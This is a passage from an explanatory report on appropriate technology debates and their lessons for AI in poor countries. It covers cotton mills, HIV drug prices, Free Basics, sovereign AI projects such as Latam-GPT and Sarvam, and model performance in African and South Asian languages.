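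His other main reply is that modern machines in poor districts often stand idle. This is true of only some factories, so settling the question requires figures for particular industries.

The economist James Pickett collected such figures in *The Choice of Industrial Techniques in Developing Countries* (1985). He counted the machines available for each stage of making plain cotton cloth and found 2,160 possible combinations. He then compared techniques for a mill making 28 million yards a year for 20 years, using wages and efficiency typical of different countries.

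In Britain, the cheapest technique was also the most mechanised and employed 240 workers. In the poorest countries, the cheapest technique employed 3,004 people and needed $13.4 million of capital. The most mechanised mill there would have needed $24.1 million to make the same amount of cloth, employed half as many people and made a small loss instead of a $5.5 million profit. Kaldor's claim is therefore wrong for cotton mills in low-wage countries, where the simpler mill produced more per unit of capital and made more profit.

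Pickett also looked at methods closer to the village, under Indian conditions.

| How to make 28 million yards of cloth a year | Workers | Cost over 20 years | Cost if all wages were half as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One modern mill | 3,024 | $100 million | $87 million |
| About 23 factories with improved traditional tools | 11,357 | $141 million | $107 million |
| 140 factories with hand-operated tools | 47,488 | $319 million | $203 million |

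Pickett calculated the costs as present values, discounting later spending by 10 percent a year. He counted only half of the wages because employing people who would otherwise have little work costs society less than their wages. Even then, hand-operated factories cost more than twice as much as the mill, and he judged spinning and weaving at home to be "no match for modern methods". The improved traditional tools came much closer, and he thought them worth more research.

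Schumacher was right that the best technique for a poor country was often less mechanised than the best for a rich one. But that technique was usually an efficient factory with more workers and older machines, and seldom an improved village craft. Sugar was an exception. Pickett found that in parts of Africa with a long growing season, 47 small factories using a traditional open-pan process could make as much sugar as one large modern plant. The small factories would be more profitable once he adjusted prices to reflect true costs to society, and would employ about 28,000 people in factory and field instead of about 6,800.

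Pickett's figures also show how little either side could offer the poorest countries. He estimated that Ethiopia had $31 to invest for each person who joined its labour force. A job in a modern British mill required $83,333 of capital, and one in the cheapest low-wage mill required $4,458.

Pickett compared ways of making the same cloth. Verhoogen (2022) points out in *Should “appropriate technology” be revived?* that choosing a technique often means choosing a product too, since better products usually require newer and more capital-intensive methods. A country that wants to export good shirts may therefore have far fewer than 2,160 options. Verhoogen thinks much of the old movement's diagnosis is still correct but is less convinced by its remedies. The link between technique and quality matters even more in medicine, where a simple test and an advanced one seldom give equally good results.

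### Emmanuel and Rybczynski

The Marxist economist Arghiri Emmanuel attacked the appropriate technology movement in *Appropriate or underdeveloped technology?* (1982), arguing that technology chosen to suit a poor country's present conditions helps to preserve them. In the standard theory, countries should specialise in industries that use their most abundant resource, which for a poor country is cheap labour. Emmanuel thought this advice confined poor countries to low-wage work.

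He used similar reasoning in an essay on multinational companies, which the blogger azaaad discusses in *The only way left to it is to set fire to the capitalist stage*. Azaaad gives the example of Indian villages without electricity. Based on what the villagers can pay today, the appropriate choice is kerosene lamps rather than a power grid. But the grid would allow the villages to develop, and a government that waits until it is affordable may wait a very long time.

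Emmanuel also argued that a poor country is better off importing advanced technology than developing its own. Governments in rich countries pay for much of the research, so buyers elsewhere get the technology for less than it cost to develop. Japan and Italy both grew rich partly by copying. He compared Canada, where foreigners owned two-thirds of the capital, with India, where Indians owned most of the industry, and asked what Indians had gained from owning it.

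The comparison with Canada is weak, since Canada differs from India in many ways besides who owns its factories. The point about research costs is much stronger, and it applies closely to AI. Companies and investors in the United States and China pay to train frontier models, and a school in Malawi can use one for a small fraction of a cent per question. No model that Malawi trained with its own money could be nearly as cheap for the same capability. But the economic models in the previous section limit this argument by showing that imported technology can be nearly free and still suit the people who paid to develop it better than those who copy it.

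Witold Rybczynski, an architect who taught at McGill University in Montreal, criticised the appropriate technology movement from inside. He belonged to a McGill group that worked on slum housing and composting toilets, and he recalls on his website that its most successful booklet was *Stop the Five Gallon Flush*, a title that would mean little to people without flush toilets. His book *Paper Heroes* (1980) grew out of a magazine article on the movement. This Public Address' *Paper Heroes* (2019), a review of the second edition, faults the writers Rybczynski examined for promising a great deal and offering few well-executed examples.

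Emmanuel feared that poor countries would adopt simple tools and get stuck with them, while the complaint about paper promises is that hardly anybody adopted them. In *Technology Choice* (1990), Willoughby defended the movement and rejected most of the criticisms as misdirected. He accepted that the political ones had some force, and these cast doubt on whether appropriate technology would ever be more than marginal. If it has stayed marginal, it can't have done as much harm as Emmanuel feared or as much good as Schumacher hoped.

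### Farmer and the double standard

Paul Farmer (1959–2022) co-founded the charity Partners In Health and spent much of his career treating poor patients in rural Haiti. In *Pathologies of Power* (2003), he recalls a Haitian priest telling him that "appropriate technology" meant good things for the rich and rubbish for the poor.

Farmer objected mainly to the way health planners used cost-effectiveness analysis. An analyst takes a budget, estimates how many years of healthy life each treatment would add per dollar, and funds the best ones until the money runs out. In a very poor country the money runs out quickly, so the analysis rules out treatments that any hospital in Boston provides. Farmer argued that the size of the budget was a decision, made in a world with more wealth than ever before, and that an analyst who treats it as fixed presents inequality as a technical finding. He took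 the principle of a "preferential option for the poor" from liberation theology, a movement in the Latin American Catholic Church. Under this principle, the poorest and sickest have the first claim on good care.

Paul Farmer and his colleagues tried to show that poor countries could treat tuberculosis that resists the standard drugs, which health authorities had considered too expensive and too difficult to treat there. In a slum district of Lima, local health workers visited patients at home and supervised up to two years of treatment with the costly second-line drugs. In 2003 Carole Mitnick, Farmer and others reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 83 percent of the 66 patients who had completed at least four months of treatment were probably cured.

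HIV was the larger case. From 1996, combinations of three drugs made the infection a manageable illness in rich countries. In 2000 the lowest price that the original manufacturers offered poor countries was about $10,400 per patient a year. Many experts advised poor countries to focus on prevention. Elliot Marseille, Paul Hofmann and James Kahn estimated in *The Lancet* in 2002 that prevention was at least 28 times as cost-effective as treatment in sub-Saharan Africa. Others thought the treatment too complex. Andrew Natsios, head of the US aid agency, said in 2001 that many Africans did not use clocks and could not take the pills at the right times.

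In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of three HIV drugs to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves, so Cipla and its competitors could make copies. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poor countries, was paying less than $45 per patient per year for a better combination.

| Year | Price per patient a year | Patients treated for $1 million |
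|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $10,400 | 96 |
| 2001 | $350 | 2,857 |
| 2023 | $45 | 22,222 |

About 30 million people were taking HIV drugs by then. The worry about clocks also proved wrong. Edward Mills and colleagues combined studies of how reliably patients took their pills and reported in 2006 that 77 percent of African patients took them adequately, compared with 55 percent in North America.

The experts' arithmetic was reasonable at the prices of 2000, when a million dollars treated fewer than a hundred people. They were wrong to assume that the drugs were inherently expensive, because most of the price came from patents. A useful test for other expensive tools is how much they cost to make, since competition can bring the price down to about that level. A pill or a program can therefore become very cheap, while a radiotherapy machine stays expensive because it needs costly parts, a shielded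 room and trained staff. Even at lower prices, treatment on this scale depended on billions of dollars from the Global Fund and the US government.

Treatment was complex, and health programmes responded by simplifying the care while keeping the drugs. They gave most patients the same combination and let nurses manage it. The DART trial, which followed about 3,300 patients in Uganda and Zimbabwe, tested whether doctors could leave out the routine laboratory tests that were standard in rich countries. After five years, 87 percent of the patients without the tests were alive, compared with 90 percent of those who had them. Most of the benefit came from the drugs, and a programme that insisted on European standards of laboratory testing would have reached far fewer people.

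### Simpler and just as good

Oral rehydration therapy shows that simple tools can be first-rate. Cholera kills by making the intestine pour out water and salt. Doctors used to replace the fluid through a needle in a vein, which required sterile bags and trained staff. In the 1960s researchers established that a cholera patient's intestine can still absorb glucose, and that it takes up sodium along with it. Water follows the sodium, so a drink with the right proportions of sugar and salt can replace what the patient loses.

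During the 1971 war that created Bangladesh, cholera spread through refugee camps in India, and the doctor Dilip Mahalanabis ran short of intravenous fluid. His staff mixed packets of sugar and salts, and relatives gave patients the solution by the cupful. Fewer than 4 percent of his patients died, compared with the roughly 30 percent who might have died without enough fluid.

Later trials compared the two treatments directly, and a 2006 Cochrane review by Lisa Hartling and colleagues combined 17 of them, all in children with dehydration from stomach infections. About one child in 25 who started with the drink ended up needing a drip. Patients in shock still need a drip from the start. For everyone else the drink works about as well, and American paediatricians recommend it for their own patients.

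A good test for a double standard is whether the experts who recommend a simple tool would use it for their own families. Oral rehydration passes this test. Advising a country to spend its HIV money only on prevention failed it, because condoms cannot help a person who is already dying of AIDS, and no expert with the infection would have gone without antiretroviral drugs.

The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose a budget covers either 1,000 patients on a treatment that cures 90 percent of them or 5,000 on one that cures 70 percent. The weaker treatment cures 3,500 people and the stronger one 900. A health minister with that budget should choose the weaker treatment, even though no rich country would use it. Farmer would ask the minister's foreign donors to explain why the budget can't be larger. The minister's choice and Farmer's demand can both be right, because only the donors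 can change the budget. But if the minister calls the weaker treatment "appropriate," the donors can more easily avoid explaining its size.

### Free Basics

The argument turned to internet access in 2015. Facebook had persuaded mobile operators in several poor countries to let customers use a small set of websites without paying for data. The sites were mostly text and included Facebook, Wikipedia, news, weather and health information. Facebook started the service in India with Reliance Communications in February 2015 and later renamed it Free Basics.

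Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, defended it in the *Times of India* that December. He wrote that public libraries do not have every book and public hospitals do not offer every treatment, yet both do a great deal of good. He added that half of the people who first went online through the service were paying for the full internet within 30 days. Opponents such as Nikhil Pahwa, who ran the news site MediaNama and helped lead the Save the Internet campaign, answered that a library is not owned by one of the authors on its shelves. They argued that poor people would get only the part of the internet that Facebook chose, and that Indian companies outside the service would struggle to reach them. Pahwa pointed to alternatives such as a limited allowance of free data for any site.

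On 8 February 2016 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India barred operators from charging different prices for data based on its content, except in emergencies. The regulator reasoned that most Indians were not yet online, so operators who could set the terms of access would shape what the internet was for these new users. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

Defenders of Free Basics compared it with having no internet, and opponents compared it with the full internet. Which comparison was right depended on what poor Indians would otherwise have had. In September 2016 a new operator, Jio, entered the market with very cheap data, and the average price of a gigabyte fell from about 270 rupees in 2014 to about 12 in 2018. Hundreds of millions of people could soon afford the full internet, so the opponents' comparison was the more accurate one in India. The ban did not cause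 the fall in prices, though, and a country without a company like Jio might have had to wait much longer for cheap data. Free Basics continued in dozens of countries. Researchers for the citizen-media network Global Voices tried it in six of them in 2017 and found little local content and poor coverage of local languages.

### The argument for frontier AI

Supporters of the best available AI can claim that it already reaches people whom the full internet does not. Callers in Zambia talk to ChatGPT on ordinary phones, and text messages need very little data. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), Daniel Björkegren and colleagues studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who sent about 40,000 questions to a chatbot through WhatsApp. The average web page returned by a search for the same questions used about 3,000 times as much data as a chatbot answer. Other teachers, who did not know which was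 which, rated the chatbot's answers as more relevant, helpful and correct than the search results. A large model can therefore be easier to use on a weak connection than the web, because the model runs in a distant data centre.

AI prices have fallen much faster than those of HIV drugs. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. A clinic that asks 100 questions a day for 300 days a year, at 1,000 tokens for each question and answer, uses 30 million tokens, so its annual bill would have fallen from $600 to $2.10. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year,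 depending on the task. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that it falls about tenfold every 12 months.

These figures are for a fixed level of capability. The newest and most capable models still cost far more, and many write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A question in an African or Indian language can also take several times as many tokens as the same question in English. If the price of a capability falls tenfold a year, an institution that can pay only a hundredth of today's price will get today's best models about two years late. For most uses of AI, that delay is more tolerable than the much longer wait for HIV drugs in Africa, during which millions of patients died.

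Bill Gates has argued that institutions without specialists have the most to gain from AI. In June 2025 he told an audience at the African Union in Addis Ababa that African countries could build AI into their health systems as they created them, much as many had skipped traditional banking for mobile money. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 primary clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. Gates noted that sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly six million health workers. A capable model improves on already good advice at a Boston hospital, but it may give a rural clinic expert advice for the first time. A later section covers field trials that test whether nurses can act on the advice and whether patients recover as a result.

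Farmer's test applies here too. If a tuberculosis screener on a phone finds as many cases as a radiologist would, it is like oral rehydration, and few people would call it second-rate. A cheap chatbot that makes more mistakes than the one rich patients use is closer to Free Basics. AI companies sell better models to people who pay, in rich and poor countries alike, but in India they have recently given some of the better versions away. From late 2025, Jio offered subscribers on certain plans 18 free months of Google's paid AI service, and OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its paid plans. Both companies expect some of these people to pay when the offers end, so the free access may not last.

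Sceptics reply that having access to a tool doesn't mean people will use it. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, reported in 2025 that 3.1 billion people lived within range of mobile internet but did not use it, about ten times the number who lived out of range. The usual reasons are the price of a phone, weak reading or digital skills, and a lack of useful content in the person's language. AI follows the same pattern. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. The gap had widened over the previous six months, although capable chatbots were free in most countries.

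*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates progress in AI models from the slower work of building applications and the still slower work of changing how organisations operate. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power because owners first had to rebuild their plants around it. On this view, a better or cheaper model does little for a clinic until someone has decided who will use it, when, and what to do if its output conflicts with the nurse's judgement.

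Some clinics drop out at each step between having access to a model and using it regularly. Suppose 1,000 clinics have a phone signal, and so have access to a frontier model. If 60 percent have a working smartphone for staff, half of those try the model, and half of the ones that try it keep using it, then 150 clinics use it regularly.

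## The case for local control over the technology

A clinic that uses a frontier model every day depends on the company that runs the model. The company can raise the price, change the model or close the service, as suppliers have done in cases covered in a later section. Some people therefore think the debate over simple and advanced tools should start with who can inspect, run, repair, alter and replace a tool. They care about a tool's size only where it affects who can do these things.

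### Dependency theory and Frances Stewart

This position has roots in dependency theory, which Latin American economists developed after the Second World War. Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine who led the United Nations' economic commission for the region, described a world divided into an industrial centre and a periphery that sold it raw materials. He argued that raw materials tended to become cheaper relative to manufactured goods. A country that once paid for a tractor with ten tonnes of coffee might later need twelve. He wanted the periphery to manufacture more of its own goods.

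Several countries built new factories, but these ran on foreign machines, patents and parts. The Brazilian economist Theotônio dos Santos called this a new form of dependence, because a country that assembled its own cars still needed foreign currency and foreign suppliers to keep production going. The economist Constantine Vaitsos studied drug companies in Colombia in the late 1960s and found that local subsidiaries of foreign firms paid their parent companies about two and a half times the world price for ingredients. In 1970 five Andean countries agreed to generally refuse technology contracts that tied the buyer to one source of supplies.

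The Oxford economist Frances Stewart joined these ideas to the appropriate technology debate in *Technology and Underdevelopment* (1977). One of her case studies was maize milling in Kenya. Large roller mills produced fine, sifted flour in packets. Small hammer mills ground the whole maize that customers brought in, needed much less capital per job and kept more of the nutrients. Insisting on the packaged flour therefore left little choice of machine.

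Stewart listed four problems with relying on imported technology: its price, the loss of control over decisions, features designed for someone else's needs, and a weak local capacity for research and invention. Weak research prolongs the other problems, because a country that cannot develop technology has to keep buying it and struggles to judge what it buys.

Supporters of local control object to importing both advanced machinery and simple tools. Advanced machinery makes a country depend on the manufacturer for parts, upgrades and advice. A simple tool costs less, but if engineers in London design it and a charity pays for it, the people who use it learn little about designing the next one. Stewart supported simpler techniques, but she wanted poor countries to develop them through their own research and to trade technology with each other.

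South Korea and Taiwan were awkward cases for dependency theorists, since both imported a great deal of technology and became rich. But their firms worked hard to master what they imported, so the two cases are better evidence against isolation than against local control.

### Sovereign AI

Governments now make similar arguments under the name of sovereign AI. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) defines this as a country's or region's capacity to control its AI systems so that they fit its interests, laws, culture and security needs. When Chile launched a Latin American language model in February 2026, President Gabriel Boric said, "We're at the table — we're not on the menu," according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026).

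Álvaro Soto directs Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), which coordinated the project. He doubts that foreign companies will ever prioritize the region's needs. If Latin American schools asked one of the leading models for an example, he said, it would probably talk about George Washington. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, has published a similar warning that Western technology could squeeze out tools that under-represented communities build for themselves.

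Ravindran and colleagues define India as sovereign if it keeps the capacity to specify, design, deploy, govern, operate, inspect and adapt its AI systems. They do not want India to copy the very expensive model-building programmes of the United States and China, or to remain a user of foreign AI that adds only local interfaces and safeguards.

### Five tests of control

The same idea gives five tests for a single tool. An institution can inspect a tool if it, or someone it trusts, can find out how the tool works and how often it fails there. It can run the tool if the tool keeps working without the supplier's permission. It can repair the tool if someone within reach can fix a fault, and alter the tool if it can change what the tool does. It can replace the tool if it can switch to another without losing its records or stopping work.

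| Test | Chatbot on a foreign company's cloud | Locked phone app that works offline | Open-weight model on a national server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Staff can test its answers | Staff can test its answers | Experts can also examine the model |
| Run | While the supplier allows it | Until the phone's software changes | While someone maintains the server |
| Repair | Supplier only | Supplier only | Local engineers |
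| Alter | Instructions and reference documents | No | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| Replace | Easy if records are kept elsewhere | Hard if records stay in the app | Easy, as other open models can use the server |

The phone app is the smallest of the three systems and gives its users the least control. The model on the national server may have a hundred billion parameters. Size still matters indirectly, because a small model runs on cheaper hardware, which more institutions can afford.

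Open-weight models do not fully pass the first test. The World Bank distinguishes them from open-source models, whose developers also publish the source code and training data. A health ministry could check the training data to see whether a model had learned from any medical text in the ministry's own language, but if it has only the parameters, it can only test the model and guess.

### Adopt, adapt, advance

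The World Bank thinks countries should gain these abilities in order. They should first adopt AI, which means using finished products such as chatbots. Adoption is quick because vendors provide most of what is needed. But the Bank warns that a country that only adopts AI may become too dependent on foreign providers and end up with tools that suit it poorly.

The next step is to adapt a model, most simply by connecting it to local documents. Buenos Aires did this with Boti, a WhatsApp chatbot that guides residents through more than 1,300 government procedures. This lets a city correct an outdated answer by editing a document instead of retraining the model. But Boti relies on Amazon's technology and on WhatsApp, which Meta owns, so the city has gained more control over changing the chatbot than over running it.

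More resource-intensive methods change the model itself. Besides fine-tuning, the Bank describes continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model on a very large new body of text to give it new knowledge. This requires AI engineers and advanced chips.

The last step, advancing, means training new models from scratch. The Bank expects few countries to compete at the frontier. It puts the projected 2026 capital spending of five American companies at $775 billion, more than Argentina's annual output of $681 billion. Other countries can use the resulting models for far less, which is the advantage Emmanuel saw in importing technology.

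This advice depends on companies continuing to share their models. The Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025. Meta, whose open models many countries have adapted, released its recent Muse Spark model without publishing the parameters. Models that are already open will stay open, but they will become outdated. Even an open model needs chips and data centres that a few countries control. The Bank nevertheless thinks that poor electricity, connectivity and skills at home hold back most developing countries more than geopolitics does.

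Critics of this sequence fear that a country that only adapts models will never learn to build them. Engineers learn the hardest skills, such as preparing trillions of words of text and keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks, only by training a model from scratch. Soto compares Latin American researchers without such models to people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging but don't have a scanner. An adapted model also keeps the original's biases and its way of splitting words into tokens, which fine-tuning may not be able to correct.

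The Bank's own example of progress can support either side. Intel opened its assembly plant in Penang in 1972, and Malaysia assembled and manufactured chips for more than fifty years before a Malaysian company, SkyeChip, launched the country's first locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025. Samsung in South Korea decided in 1983 to make advanced memory chips, licensed a design from the American company Micron, and was the world's largest producer about ten years later. Samsung was part of a wealthy conglomerate that could absorb years of losses. The contrast suggests that adapting technology leads to building it mainly where someone pays for the harder work before it makes money.

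A country can also practise building AI by training a small model from scratch, which costs a tiny fraction of what a frontier model does.

### What four projects have built

Nearly 200 professionals and more than 60 institutions in 15 countries helped build Latam-GPT, the model that Boric launched. They started with Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and continued its training on about 230 billion words of Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous-language text that they had permission to use. They then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, counts 2.6 million documents from 20 Latin American countries and Spain.

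The region supplied the text and much of the labour, but Araujo's *Local Knowledge at a Price* points out that the parameters "start life as Meta's model". Latam-GPT is available under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, which requires the name of any derived model to begin with "Llama", so its full name is Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0. CENIA built the first version on Amazon's cloud and plans to move training to a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, which invested $10 million in the centre. For now the model runs on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft has promised $250,000 in credits for it until February 2027, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

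Few people seem to use Latam-GPT so far. In 2025, several Chilean municipalities were testing it to reduce school dropout and improve health services, and the Chilean company Digevo planned to build customer service programs with it. CENIA published the model's parameters on 1 June 2026. About a month later, its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, showed 891 recent downloads. One download can serve thousands of people, so the count is only a rough sign of interest. But in October TeleSemana still described the project as a base for future services, not a finished application. In November Chile's government, by then under a new president, signed an agreement with OpenAI to modernise public services, including health, according to 24 Horas' *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica* (2026).

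The Indian company Sarvam went further and trained its own models. It had first modified foreign ones, including one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2025. The government's IndiaAI Mission then gave it access to more than 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. In February 2026 Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained entirely in India, though the chips came from an American company. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, six months of computing would cost about $35 million, more than sixty times the $550,000 that Latam-GPT cost to develop.

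Sarvam sells voice assistants and similar services to companies and public bodies. In 2025 India's identity authority arranged to run Sarvam's technology on its own servers, for uses such as collecting voice feedback in ten languages. That agreement predates the two new models, but it satisfies the second test unusually well because the authority doesn't have to send data to an outside cloud.

InkubaLM, a model from the South African company Lelapa AI, has only 0.4 billion parameters. Lelapa trained it from scratch on isiZulu, isiXhosa, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, with some English and French. The local contribution was therefore larger than in Latam-GPT, though Lelapa also needed foreign chips. Jade Abbott, Lelapa's chief technology officer, explains in *Ecologies and Economics of Language AI in Practice* that "Inkuba" is Zulu for dung beetle, an insect that can move many times its own weight.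 Abbott describes transcription and translation tools as the company's main technologies, so InkubaLM matters more as research than as a product.

Lelapa also tries to keep control of the data. It helped create a licence for African speech recordings that lets African institutions use them commercially for free and requires others to pay. Abbott described how the fees could pay for one full-time transcriber, then two, then four. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, similarly worried that foreign companies would use recordings of its language to make products and sell them back to Māori. It wrote its own licence, which ties access to Māori customs and values.

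SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, a national programme. AI Singapore trained the first versions from scratch in 2023, with three and seven billion parameters. It later switched to further training foreign open models, first Meta's Llama, then Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The parameters now come mostly from abroad, while the regional text, the tests and the engineers are local. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built Sahabat-AI, a set of models for Indonesian languages, from one version of SEA-LION.

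Singapore had good reason to take the Bank's steps in reverse order. Foreign open models improved so quickly that its own small ones could not keep up. Because it had its own data and tests, it could change foreign suppliers without starting again, which meets the fifth test. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, Araujo (2026) takes a similar view of Latam-GPT, arguing that newer open models will quickly overtake any model but that regional text and tests can help shape each new one. On this view, a country that can afford its own model or its own data, but not both, should pay for the data.

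### Control for an institution that will never train a model

District hospitals and school authorities will not train models, and most have nobody who could modify one. Their control over the technology depends mainly on contract terms, data formats and access to people who can help.

A district hospital might use a program to sort chest X-rays. The hospital can inspect the program if the supplier provides test results for similar patients and a log of every reading, which staff can compare with later diagnoses. It can run the program if the readings continue when the internet fails or the contract ends. Repairing the program requires a technician in the region who has the manuals, passwords and legal permission. The hospital can alter the program if it can change the score at which a patient is flagged, for example to send more people for confirmatory tests when money for them arrives.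 It can replace the program if the images and readings are in a standard format that a competitor's software can open.

A school authority that offers pupils an AI tutor mostly needs to be able to alter it. When the national syllabus changes, its staff should be able to replace the documents the tutor draws on without waiting for a company abroad. The authority also needs to keep pupils' records outside the tutor, or it will lose them when it changes tutors.

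Some of these abilities need skilled people whom one hospital cannot afford. If 100 hospitals each hired a technician to look after a server, few of those 100 technicians would know how to test or fine-tune a model. A shared service might employ ten engineers who did. It could host an open model, test each new version on local patients, and send someone when equipment failed. Ravindran and colleagues want public infrastructure of this kind for India.

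Health ministries already share software in this way. DHIS2, an open-source system for collecting health statistics, grew out of work in South Africa after apartheid, and the University of Oslo now coordinates its development. More than 70 poorer countries use it. District hospitals do not write its code, but their ministry can run it on its own servers and hire regional specialists to modify it. The model has limits, since foreign donors fund much of the system's central development.

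### Objections and replies

Local projects can duplicate each other's work. The World Bank counts 35 language models that developers in Southeast Asia released for the region between 2020 and 2024, and several of them cover more than ten of the same languages. Rivero adds that large companies can adapt their existing models to Spanish and Portuguese at little extra cost. Alejandro Barros, a university professor in Chile, said that Latam-GPT's tiny budget gave it "no chance" against the major models.

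Supporters reply that the aim is not to win that competition. The spending also pays for training, and countries can share the result, as the Latin American institutions did. Rivero thinks the project's real value may be the experience that hundreds of technologists gained. This is a fair defence of a $550,000 project but a weaker one of spending tens of millions, because a country could train engineers for less. Sharing also has risks. In 2009 the South American union UNASUR announced a fibre-optic network to reduce reliance on internet routes through the United States, but members disagreed, money ran short, and the network was never built.

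Governments may also protect weak products out of national pride. In the 1980s, Brazil reserved its market for small computers for Brazilian firms, and its buyers paid much more than Americans did for comparable machines. If a ministry forced clinics to use a national model that made more diagnostic errors than a foreign one, the policy would harm patients. This danger is real, because in early tests Latam-GPT did better than Meta's own version on questions about the region's culture but worse on general reasoning.

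The best reply is that a government can fund a local model without requiring anyone to use it. It can publish the model's results beside those of foreign systems on the same local cases and let each hospital choose. Supporters of local industry may object that new products need guaranteed customers to improve. As a compromise, the government could guarantee purchases for low-risk work, such as translating forms, until a set date.

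The strongest objection is that sovereign AI may give control to a government rather than to the institution. A hospital that moves from a foreign cloud to a ministry's server still cannot run or alter the system on its own. The ministry may be slower than a company to fix faults, and it has more reason to read what doctors and patients type. A government could also use a national model in schools to keep pupils from learning about its critics.

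Supporters can answer that institutions should hold some of the power. Hospitals could sit on the board of the shared service, limit what it stores, and keep the right to leave with their records. If the service publishes its model's parameters, a university or a group of hospitals can run a copy without relying on the ministry. These safeguards work only where courts and officials respect them. Where a government punishes its critics, a patient's questions may be safer with a foreign company that the police cannot easily force to hand them over, even though the hospital has almost no control over the company.

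## How well small and large systems perform where they are used

A hospital gains little from running its own system if that system gives much worse answers than one it could rent. The three positions rest on different beliefs about how much worse the answers are. Small models are generally less capable than large ones, but large models also lose some ability in languages, clinics and fields their developers did not have in mind, a loss called context mismatch.

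### What large models lose in other languages

The World Bank puts the average accuracy gap between 16 African languages and English or French at about 45 percentage points. The figure goes back to *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), which found a smaller gap. Professional translators put three English tests into African languages: 500 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as geography and international law, 250 school maths problems, and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Six proprietary and ten open models averaged 62.8 percent in English, 56.3 in French and 33.9 in the African languages, a gap of about 29 points with English and 22 with French. The African score was about 46 percent lower than the English one, which is probably where the Bank's number comes from.

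The gap varied a great deal between languages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best overall in the African languages.

| Language | Knowledge questions GPT-4o got right | Maths problems GPT-4o got right |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87% | 84% |
| French | 83% | 69% |
| Swahili | 77% | 79% |
| Hausa | 67% | 65% |
| Zulu | 68% | 57% |
| Wolof | 38% | 28% |
| Ewe | 34% | 9% |

On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o was not much better in Ewe than random guessing, which would get 25 percent right. But it solved more maths problems in Swahili than in French. The languages with the lowest scores have the least text online. For Ewe, Wolof and three other languages, developers could draw on fewer than 50 million characters each, about as much as 80 long books.

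Translating the questions into English first helped some models. Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, solved 29 percent of the maths problems in African languages, and 46 percent after a small translation model translated them into English. GPT-4o's score fell from 53 to 43 percent with the translations, probably because the translation model introduced errors.

These results are two years old, and some figures still cited are older. The World Bank's 2026 report repeats that ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20 percent of sentences in Hausa, a figure that cannot be true of a model that answers two-thirds of exam questions in the language. Chatham House argues that community-built AI will probably do better on local questions, citing in part a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored zero at translating Zulu. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives results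 for models from around the start of 2025 on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. On average, every model still did better in English than in the African languages, and translating into an African language was especially hard.

*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) also covers South Asian languages. It compares general models with Microsoft's and Google's translation services on texts for use in a health crisis. Its scores, shown below, run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human translation.

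| From English into | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Better of the two translation services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 36.7 | 37.6 | 40.6 | 46.1 (Microsoft) |
| Bengali | 16.6 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 21.5 (Microsoft) |
| Marathi | 14.0 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 16.2 (Microsoft) |
| Swahili | 34.0 | 33.5 | 34.8 | 36.5 (Google) |

Scores are not comparable across rows, because languages that pack more meaning into each word score lower. Within each row, GPT-5.4 did little better than GPT-4o, the cheaper mini version beat the full model, and a specialised translation service beat both. The measure may understate the quality of the strongest models, since a good translation scores lower when its wording differs from the human one. Even so, a ministry that needs leaflets in Bengali has no reason to assume that the most capable general model is the best choice.

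A model's own account of its abilities isn't a reliable guide either. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 left Balinese off its list of supported languages, then translated a Balinese sentence correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with Akan, a language of Ghana. One correct sentence is weak evidence of ability, but an institution that relied on such a list could reject a usable tool without trying it.

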